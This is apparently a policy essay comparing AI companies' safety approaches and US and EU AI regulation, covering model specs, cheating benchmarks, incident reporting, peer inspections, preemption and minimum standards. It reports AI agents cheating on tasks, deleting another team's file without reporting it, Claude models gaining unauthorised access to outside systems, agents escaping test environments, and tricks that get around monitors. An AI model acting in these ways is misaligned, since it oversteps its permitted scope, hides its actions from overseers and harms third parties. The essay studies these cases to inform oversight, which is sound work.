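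OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 to make faithfulness to people's intentions its foundation. A model should serve what people value, within firm limits and under human oversight, and should normally treat their instructions as the best guide to what they value. Anthropic relies more on the model having good values of its own. Its constitution tells Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests even when they come from Anthropic, but not to resist people who want to correct it or shut it down.

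Both companies set some absolute limits, explain their reasons, and expect the model to use judgement where its instructions run out, so their methods differ less than "rules against values" suggests. But the methods could plausibly fail in different circumstances. A model that puts people's intentions first might go along with a harmful plan that its limits don't cover, while a model that acts on its own values might refuse a reasonable request, or do something worse, because training gave it slightly wrong values. If the methods do fail in different circumstances, society is safer with both in use than with one, at least for harms it can recover from.

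To find out which works better, researchers would need to change the document and keep everything else the same:

1. Take one partly trained model and make several copies.
2. Train half of the copies to follow one document and half to follow the other, with the same amount of data and computing.
3. Test all the copies on situations that neither company has seen, including some in which a user's instructions would hurt somebody else.
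4. Have people who don't know which document a copy was trained on judge the results.

The tests would have to be large. Researchers would need about 550 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that misbehaves 4% of the time from one that does so 8% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. That would compare only two models, and because training involves chance, researchers would need to train several models on each document to know that the document caused the difference.

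Comparing the companies' finished products is much cheaper but much less informative, because ChatGPT and Claude differ in their training data, size, tools, filters and customers as well as in their governing documents. If one behaves better, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows how serious this problem is. Its cheating test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The main results below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

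| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But cheating also varies widely among models from the same company, which share a document. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, both from Anthropic, are ten percentage points apart, about three times the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5, and Google DeepMind's models are up to 55 points apart. Things other than the document clearly matter a great deal, so the ranking alone doesn't show that both companies' documents work or that OpenAI's works slightly better.

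The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The ranking changes with the test. When Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read, Google's newest models were among the hardest to fool.

So the tracker is useful to a customer who wants an agent that rarely cheats on tasks like these, but other developers can't learn from it how to match Astra. The most promising clue is the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, because two models from one company probably have more in common than two from rivals. If Anthropic published what it changed, other companies could try the same changes one at a time.

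### What has to be the same

Companies can learn from their different approaches to safety only if they measure the results the same way. That requires shared tests, disclosure rules, and a definition of what counts as an incident.

Even the word "cheating" has no agreed meaning. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts only broken rules and actions outside the permitted scope, so an agent that deleted another team's file might be cheating under only one of these definitions. AISI also relies on an automated monitor that can miss cases, so the *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its figures as lower bounds. Equal cheating rates from the two organisations would therefore not mean the same thing.

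The number of incidents a company finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It found the fourth only after noticing, while gathering records for METR, that the first search had missed some records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

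A company that never searched its records could have reported no incidents and looked safer than Anthropic. Every company should therefore publish how many records it searched, how it searched them, and what it counted as an incident. In its last search, Anthropic looked for cases of "similar or worse severity", so another company that included minor ones could report a much higher number for the same behaviour.

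A shared deadline for reporting incidents would require a company to report one whether or not the victim had noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved, according to Faisal. OpenAI supports common standards in principle, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability at leading AI companies.

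### When everyone uses the same test

If every company relies on the same safety test, a flaw that the test misses will go undetected at all of them.

Suppose five companies' models share a dangerous flaw, and the common test has a 20% chance of missing it. With only that test, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the flaw. Now suppose each company also runs a test of its own, which misses the flaw half the time, and all the tests fail independently. A company that keeps its results to itself still has a 10% chance of missing the flaw. If the companies share their results, the chance that they all miss it is

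0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.6%

So even mediocre tests are worth adding if they differ from the common one and companies share their results. Real tests will do worse than this because their designers have assumptions in common, as the students who wrote the missile program did.

A popular test can also lose its value. Once companies adjust their models to score well on it, a good score may show only that they prepared for it. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Somebody still has to replace them regularly, since developers can learn what kind of behaviour lowers a score without seeing the exact questions.

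An outside tester can also be a shared weakness. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. If other developers had used the same set-up, the same error could have affected them all.

METR is unusually central because it proposed the framework design, compares companies' frameworks, and assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. Later reviews should have different terms. In November, METR also became one of four outside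 groups in OpenAI's embedded assessments, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

METR's experience with both companies helps it compare them, but anything it tends to overlook may go unnoticed at both. OpenAI's use of four assessors partly addresses this, but if each covers a different topic, every topic still depends on one group. The arrangement would work better if at least two of them examined the same question separately before seeing each other's conclusions.

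### Paying rivals to inspect each other

Companies could also inspect one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for whoever starts "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections between leading AI companies. According to Manifund, the inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI escaping its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders contribute twice that additional amount. The prize has no deadline, and the fund will also consider grants to help people prepare an inspection.

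A rival's engineers would bring knowledge that few outside assessors have, because they run similar systems every day and know which shortcuts a team under pressure is likely to take. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, OpenAI's engineers could have checked whether Anthropic's tests were really offline. The independent supervisor would be there to stop inspectors from stealing trade secrets or exaggerating a competitor's faults.

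The arrangement could still fail. Two companies that inspect each other may both go easy, hoping for leniency in return. Their engineers may have trained in the same places and share the same blind spots, and lawyers may object to close cooperation between competitors. The prize money is trivial for companies of this size, so the prize may help most by giving employees who already favour inspections a concrete proposal to put to their managers.

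Inspectors should therefore publish at least a short account of what they examined and how many serious problems they found, even if they keep the details secret until the company has fixed the problems. The supervisor could also plant some known faults beforehand. If the inspectors found only two out of ten, a report of no other serious problems would be weak evidence that there were none.

### A rule for sorting practices

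A safety lead can sort each practice by asking these questions in order:

1. Do outsiders need it in order to compare companies? If so, companies should do it alike.
2. Could one company's failure harm everyone, and is there good evidence for a particular way to prevent it? If so, they should all adopt that way.
3. Is it unclear which method works best, and could people recover if one failed? If so, companies should try different methods and publish the results.

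| Practice | Alike or different | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core tests, incident definitions and disclosure deadlines | Alike | Nobody can compare companies without them |
| Cutting models off from the internet during hacking tests, and checking that it worked | Alike | An escape can harm outsiders, and engineers know how to prevent many of them |
| Internal audit and a senior risk officer | Alike | Other industries have long experience with both |
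| Documents that tell models how to behave | Different | Nobody has shown which works better |
| Monitors and filters | Partly different | An attack that beats one company's safeguards shouldn't beat everyone's |
| Additional tests and assessors | Different | They can find what the common tests miss |

Companies should share information about attacks and failures even where their methods differ. If OpenAI finds a way around its monitor, Anthropic can check whether the same trick works on its own. The exact design of each monitor can stay secret, since publishing it would help attackers.

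Companies may need to adopt a safety practice together if adopting it alone would put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A company that accepts this overhead while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage, so it may drop the monitoring even if it works. Companies should first test several kinds of monitor, then agree to all accept the overhead of whichever kind proves effective.

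The rule doesn't settle what a company should do when a single failure could harm everyone and nobody knows how to prevent it. An untested safeguard doesn't become safe because other companies use the same one or because they use different ones. In this case, the company should keep the system contained and continue studying it until there is good evidence that some safeguard works.

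## One set of rules or several

A country that passes the wrong AI safety law may live with it for years, while a company can drop a bad safety practice within weeks. If every place has the same law, companies have less paperwork, but nobody finds out whether a different law would have worked better. In the United States, the choice between one law and several has led to a long argument over preemption, which is whether federal law should override state laws.

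### A law as an option

The usual argument for several laws goes back to 1932, when the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". *Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin, 2008) works out what such an experiment is worth by treating a new policy as an option that lawmakers can drop, much like the foundation's trial of a new agenda. A bad policy does harm only until lawmakers repeal it, while they can keep a good one indefinitely.

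In his example, the existing policy yields social benefits worth $50 a year. A new policy costs $20 to introduce and has a 20% chance of yielding $120 a year and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. Its average yield is only $24 a year. But suppose that one year's trial shows whether it works, and that lawmakers discount future benefits by 10% a year. Keeping the old policy for ever is worth $500. Trying the new one, and going back if it fails, is worth

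−20 + 0.2 × 1,200 + 0.8 × 455 = $584

Here 1,200 is the value of $120 a year for ever, and 455 is the value of returning to the old policy a year late. (Listokin gets $586 because he doesn't discount the new policy's first year.)

The advantage shrinks if the results take longer to arrive.

| Years before lawmakers know whether the new policy works | Value of trying it first |
|---|---|
| 1 | $584 |
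| 2 | $551 |
| 3 | $521 |
| 4 | $493 |

After four years, the trial is worth less than the $500 from leaving things alone. AI laws can easily be that slow. Colorado passed one in 2024 but postponed its start to the end of June 2026, so for two years nobody could learn from its effects.

The argument also depends on being able to undo the damage. Listokin distinguishes catastrophic harm from irreversible harm. An economy may recover from an enormous one-off loss, and lawmakers can learn from it, but a species' extinction is permanent. For policies with irreversible effects, he recommends waiting for more information. An AI takeover would be irreversible, and no state should run an experiment that risks one.

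### Why states experiment too little

A second state makes risky experiments more attractive, because it can watch the first and copy whatever works. Suppose the new policy has only an 8% chance of success. Trying it is then worth $494 to the state that goes first, $6 less than the $500 from doing nothing. But each state that waits a year and copies a success, at no cost, gets $551, a gain of $51.

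The country benefits, but no single state has a reason to volunteer. Klinger and colleagues described the same problem in research, where whoever keeps an alternative alive bears the whole burden. Listokin therefore wants the federal government to give states grants in many cases where it now overrides their laws. He adds that courts are most likely to strike down state laws that cover the same ground as a federal law, even though lawmakers could learn the most from those laws about whether the federal one is any good.

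States may be poor experimenters for other reasons too. Listokin cites the scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, who concluded that politicians seeking re-election would run few useful experiments. States also copy one another without waiting for results. According to an account on National Review's site, laws often spread through interest-group campaigns, as when a professional network carried a model law on reporting child abuse from state to state. If forty states copy a law before the first has results, they all rely on the same untested approach.

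A national government can also experiment. Wiseman and Owen (2018) describe rigorous trials that federal agencies designed and largely ran, and argue that weakening federal authority for the sake of experiments could backfire. A single national legislature can therefore still learn from experiments, but it has to plan them, whereas rules will vary somewhat among several states even without a plan.

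### How the Basel rules spread one mistake

If a law that applies everywhere contains a mistake, everyone makes the same mistake. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that this happened to banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

The Basel Accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. The first, from 1988, required $8 of capital behind a $100 business loan but only $4 behind a $100 home mortgage. Later rules cut the figure to as little as $1.60 for highly rated securities backed by mortgages. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy large amounts of housing debt, and when American house prices fell, many of them got into trouble at the same time. Romano told an audience at Yale that the convergence of banking rules may have contributed to the crisis, according to Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making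 Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015). In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), Romano concludes that when shared rules push banks into a bad strategy, the damage spreads around the world instead of staying in one regulator's territory.

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes keeping the Basel rules but letting countries depart from them. Other regulators would review each proposed departure, monitor the effects of those they approved, and disallow any that made the whole system riskier. Regulators would learn which rules work where, and a mistake in the common rules would no longer affect every bank.

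The main reply is that banks would have grown alike anyway. *Appreciating diversity* sets out the economists Charles Goodhart and Wolf Wagner's reasons: banks expect a government rescue if they all fail together, no single bank pays for the extra danger that its similarity creates for the system, and banks tend to copy each other. Similarly, in Beale and colleagues' model, careful banks chose identical investments without a regulator telling them to. If this is right, abolishing the common rules wouldn't bring variety back. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) complain that the third Basel accord ignored the lack of diversity among banks, so they share Romano's worry but give a different cause.

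Countries originally wanted common rules to stop banks from gaining an advantage through lax rules at home. Romano's review procedure would deal with some of that if the reviewers could spot a dangerous departure before it did harm, but they failed to spot the danger in the Basel rules themselves.

AI companies already resemble the banks in Goodhart and Wagner's account. They converged on one training recipe and wrote twelve similar safety frameworks, though no shared law required it. A single law that prescribed how to make a model safe would make this worse, because an error in the prescribed method would reach every developer. A law that only required disclosure would carry much less of this risk.

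### From the moratorium to the three-year draft

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

States kept passing AI laws. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law. Colorado's 2024 law instead covers discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

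Also in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It singled out Colorado's law, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and has contested every federal attempt since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The dispute over Colorado reached the courts, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls the state "the test case".

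The most detailed proposal came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the main terms:

- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws on the use or deployment of AI would stand.
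- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.
- Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.
- The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the federal standards.

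Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify preempting state laws.

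The sponsors narrowed the preemption in the version they introduced in July, according to Capitol Releases, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to what was left. Senators discussed a separate bill that would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but their talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). By 4 December, the three main frontier bills in Congress all left stronger state laws alone, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call a remarkable shift. None has passed, so the states' laws remain in place. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the election.

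### What it costs to obey two laws

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, object that a company can't sensibly train one model to two standards. Whether they are right depends on how the standards differ.

Sometimes two laws require the same information on different forms. The added cost is then mostly lawyers and paperwork, and it is a greater burden for smaller companies. If each extra state law cost a developer $2 million a year, fifty such laws would cost $100 million. That is a fifth of the revenue of a company that has just crossed the draft's $500 million threshold, but only 0.2% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. A patchwork of state laws may therefore help the largest developers compete with smaller rivals, even though the largest developers complain about it too.

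Sometimes one law is stricter than another. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines and needs only one procedure.

The objection is much more serious when obeying one law means breaking another. One state might require a model to adjust its answers to avoid unequal results for different groups, while another treats that adjustment as deception. A company can often comply with both laws after training by applying different filters or instructions to users in each state. But if the laws conflict over the training itself, such as which data the company may use or which tests it must pass before continuing, it would have to train two models. If a training run costs $500 million, complying with both laws would add another $500 million.

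California's and New York's frontier AI laws differ mainly in strictness and detail, so for now Frazier and Lieu's objection works better as a warning about future laws than as a description of current ones.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has a different complaint, that one large state can end up setting the rules for everybody. California has about 39 million people and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No frontier developer will leave the state to avoid a disclosure rule, and once a company has published its safety framework for California, people in Ohio can read it too, though Ohio voters had no say in the law. This is a fair point about democracy, but it weakens the complaint about fifty standards, because if every company follows California's rule nationwide, there is only one standard in practice.

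Listokin accepts that Congress should sometimes overrule a state to protect people outside it. His example is a state that approves a cheap coal-fired power station because the acid rain will fall on its neighbours. A state that let a developer take catastrophic risks would similarly endanger people elsewhere. The example justifies overruling states that are too lax, but not states that want stricter rules, unless their strictness does serious harm elsewhere.

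Defenders of state authority point to mortgage lending before 2008. Several states had passed laws against predatory mortgages, starting with North Carolina in 1999. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from most such laws, and the mortgage market collapsed a few years later. The states had noticed a real danger early, and federal preemption weakened one of the defences against it. The case is limited evidence for state authority, because many of the worst loans came from lenders that the states could still regulate. But it does show the risk when the federal government removes state protections without putting equally strong ones in their place, as the 2025 moratorium would have done for AI.

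### Europe's single law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member countries and mostly prevents their governments from adding their own restrictions in the areas it covers. The European Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on how people use AI.

A developer therefore has one text to follow. This has the drawback that Romano describes, because an error in the text reaches all 27 countries and correcting it takes an agreement between the European Parliament and the member governments. The Act does leave some room for trials by requiring each country to set up or join a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. These trials can show how to apply the law, but not much about whether a different law would be better.

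### When different laws teach anything

Listokin lists four conditions that the laboratory argument requires: a policy has similar effects in different places, separate governments run those places, people can observe the effects, and lawmakers care about the results in all of them. For AI, a legislator can check three requirements: some people must live under the rule while others don't, somebody must measure the outcome, and the results must arrive before the technology has changed so much that they no longer apply.

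Rules on the use of AI can pass this test. Suppose one state requires a person to review every job application that an AI system rejects, and a neighbouring state doesn't. Suppose also that employers wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants in the first state and 10% in the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,200 applications from each state, which a large state produces in a day.

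Researchers would still have to show that the law caused the difference. The two states may have different industries or labour markets, and *Randomizing Law* warns that statistical analysis of past policies is fraught with complications. Researchers could compare each state with its own record before the law, and use states that didn't change their laws as a check. A state could also draw lots to decide which employers must comply first, which would give a much cleaner comparison.

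Rules on training a frontier model usually fail the test. Only a few companies train such models, and each sells the same ones everywhere. If California requires a safety test before release, people in Texas get the tested model too, so there is no group using an untested model to compare them with. Catastrophes, the outcome that matters most, are also far too rare for a useful comparison. If one law held the risk of a catastrophe to 1% a year and another to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 years under each law to tell them apart with the same confidence as in the hiring example.

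| Rule | Separate places? | What researchers could measure | Would variation teach much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of AI hiring decisions | Yes | Wrongful rejections, delays | Yes |
| Limits on chatbots for children | Yes, if companies adjust them by location | Complaints, harm to users | Probably, but slowly |
| Deadlines for reporting frontier incidents | No, the shortest tends to apply everywhere | Speed and number of reports | A little, from before and after |
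| Conditions for training a frontier model | No | Near misses, since catastrophes are too rare | Very little |

Lawmakers have learned something about drafting from the states' frontier laws. The safety duties in the June draft borrow heavily from recent frontier legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion match those in California's law. Congress could see that large developers were able to operate under such duties, but nobody could tell whether the duties made a catastrophe less likely.

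The June draft overrode state rules on development and kept state rules on use, which is roughly the right place to draw the line for learning. The line is hard to apply, though, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where it should be. A state law that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm is about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, so a developer could argue in court that the law regulates development.

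If state laws on training fail the test, only one of the arguments for them is lost. California's law might still protect people as a backup while Congress does nothing, even if nobody learns from it. A legislator who wants to override the law has to offer a federal rule that protects people at least as well.

### Keeping the choice open

Congress could pass a national law that expires unless renewed. Another of Listokin's examples shows why this might help. Suppose the old policy is the present mixture of state laws and the new one is a single national law. The old policy again yields $50 a year. The new one costs $20 and has a 60% chance of yielding $120 a year and a 40% chance of yielding nothing.

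| What lawmakers do | Value |
|---|---|
| Adopt the national law permanently | $700 |
| Adopt it for three years, then drop it if it has failed | $850 |
| Wait a year for evidence, then decide | $871 |

The expiry date avoids most of what lawmakers would lose by making the national law permanent. Waiting a year does slightly better here, but only if the delay shows whether the law would work. State laws with similar wording could provide some of that evidence, which is another reason not to override them too early.

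An expiry date helps only if somebody has measured the law's results by then. Congress would need to decide at the start what to measure, collect figures from before the law took effect, and pay an independent body to report well before the law expires. Otherwise the renewal vote will depend on which side has the better lobbyists.

DLA Piper notes that the June draft's federal duties on developers would expire after three years, along with its preemption of state laws. If Congress had not agreed on a replacement by then, people would depend on whatever protections the states had ready. Congress could avoid this gap by letting the preemption expire a year or two before the safety duties.

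Three years may also be a long time. If Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applied to each of the three years, there would be about a 70% chance of it arriving before the preemption ended. States would be unable to regulate development in the years when they might most need to, and the response would depend on Congress acting quickly. On slower forecasts, a three-year term is much less worrying.

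Staged preemption would reduce that dependence:

1. Congress first sets common definitions and one place to report incidents, and states agree to accept those reports. This removes much of the duplicate paperwork without weakening any safeguard.
2. A federal regulator writes rules for training frontier models and hires the staff to enforce them.
3. Only then does federal law override state rules on training that contradict the federal ones. If the regulator misses its deadline, state law stays in force.
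4. States keep their rules on use, and report the results in a common format.

The last stage resembles a system that Sabel and Simon favour in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*. In that system, central government gives local bodies broad discretion, measures how well they perform and revises its standards accordingly. Here, the states would choose which approaches to try, and the federal government would decide what to measure.

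Congress could also borrow Romano's procedure and let a state apply to depart from the national rules. American car emissions law has long worked a little like this. California can ask for federal permission to set stricter standards than the national ones, and other states can then choose either set, so carmakers face two standards at most. These permissions depend on political support, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel several that California had already received. A carmaker can sell one version in California and another in Texas, so people can compare the results. But a stricter state rule on training frontier models would probably end up applying to everyone, so a state's application should be judged by whether it makes the whole country safer.

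## Setting a minimum that every approach must meet

Any rule that lets companies choose their own approach to safety also lets a careless company choose a bad one. Suppose four AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth, which skips most precautions, has a 20% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8, or 23.2%.

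| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| The four careful companies eliminate their risk entirely | 20.0% |
| The fifth company cuts its risk to 5% | 8.7% |
| The fifth cuts its risk to 5%, but the other four relax to 5% | 22.6% |

The main argument for a minimum is that a modest improvement at the worst company does far more good than perfection at the other four. This holds even if nobody knows which approach to safety is best. But the gain almost disappears if the careful companies start to treat the minimum as all that is expected of them. Legislators therefore have to leave them a reason to exceed it, such as the threat of lawsuits or published results that customers can compare.

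### How companies get away with less

A company that wants to do less than the minimum can move to a country with laxer rules. Moving gains it little if its old country's law covers every model sold there, though that law may not cover models the company only uses internally. The company can also look for a lenient auditor. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to find too many problems.

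Matching a careless rival is even easier, and several companies have reserved the right to do it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way, as of October 2025, to how much risk their models added to the risk from competitors' models. If a rival released a similar model with weaker safeguards, one of these companies might weaken its own.

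OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm the facts about the rival's model, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards because its contribution to the risk would be small, and promised to press the US government to act. Meta rated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Microsoft and Amazon were vaguer and mentioned only comparisons with other available tools.

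The reasoning behind these clauses is that once a terrorist can get help from one model, another company's safeguards no longer protect anybody. Williams and colleagues give several reasons this can be wrong. The terrorist may not know about the weaker model, or may find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of users. A second model that might escape control could double the chance of an escape.

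Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can judge each other's models well enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while still working out whether its own model had definitely passed a threshold. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Standards could also slip gradually. Each of the four careful companies could let its risk rise by one percentage point and truthfully argue that its increase adds less than 0.8 points to a total that was already 23.2%. If all four did this five times, the total would be 37.5%. If all four matched the fifth company's risk, the total would be 67%.

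The wording of these clauses keeps changing. Google DeepMind deleted its plainest clause in September 2025 but kept a passage that lets it adjust its security if similar public models have less security. Mengesha was still citing Anthropic's clause in 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August 2026. Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, so a legislator should check the current text before relying on any of these clauses. A binding minimum would matter more than the wording, because no company could then follow a rival below it.

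### A method, a result or an argument

A law can require a particular method, a particular result, or an argument for safety (a safety case).

| Requirement | Example | Variety it permits | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Cut models off from the internet during hacking tests | Little | Follow the letter of the rule and do the job badly |
| Result | No more than 1% of attacks get past the safeguards | A lot | Prepare for the known tests, or choose an easy one |
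| Safety case | Persuade outside experts that the model is safe to release | A lot | Leave out bad evidence, or find friendly experts |

A required method is the easiest kind of minimum to check. For example, an inspector can see whether a test machine has an internet connection. But if the law requires a bad method, every company will have the same weakness, as the banks did under the Basel rules.

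A required result leaves companies free to find their own methods, but nobody can observe a small chance of catastrophe directly. Even the fifth company, with its 20% chance of catastrophe each year, has a 51% chance of getting through three years without one. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, so the regulator has to measure something more common, such as successful attacks on a model's safeguards.

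It also matters which result the minimum measures. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House in July, treats catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. If a developer forecasts $100 billion of benefits, a model with a 5% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion. A developer with a more optimistic forecast could justify more risk.

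Safety cases suit deep uncertainty best, because the company chooses the method and the regulator only has to judge whether the evidence supports the company's argument. But a company can write a safety case without learning whether its system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A regulator could guard against this by paying a separate team to attack each argument and giving that team access to the company's records.

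A sensible law would require a specific method only where engineers already know what works, set measurable limits on harms that happen often enough to be counted, and ask for a safety case for everything else. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, demand less. They mostly require companies to disclose what they do, without requiring anyone to judge whether it is good enough.

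### Letting regulators compete

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed allowing variety among regulators too. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company has to buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper ways of meeting the goals, and the government can take away the licence of any that fails to meet them.

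Letting companies choose among licensed regulators would be useful if officials can't keep up with the technology, and it would let people compare several ways of regulating. The danger is that the regulators' customers are the companies they regulate. A strict regulator might cut the fifth company's risk from 20% to 5%, and a lenient one only to 15%. Even if the four careful companies all choose strict regulators, the fifth has an incentive to choose the lenient one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 18%, instead of 8.7% with a strict one. The government therefore has to worry much more about the worst regulator it licenses than about the average one.

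The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to such a market. It would license "independent verification organizations", which would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them up to date. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. It would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

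These are good rules, but the government has to notice a lenient verifier before a catastrophe reveals it. It could do this by repeating a random sample of each verifier's tests. The bill also requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. The developer picks and pays the auditor, and although neither may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's work.

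In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and spot-checked by other inspectors. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. AI is harder to audit than factory pollution, but the same arrangement would remove an AI auditor's most obvious reason to be lenient.

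Another gap in the July text is that the verifiers would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that spent $9 billion would face the yearly audit but not the verifiers. One that spent less than $1 billion would face neither, so this minimum may miss the careless fifth company. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so as training gets cheaper, a company could build an equally dangerous model without reaching them.

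### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had worked with Obernolte on the original FRONTIER Act, then revised it without him as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

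| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
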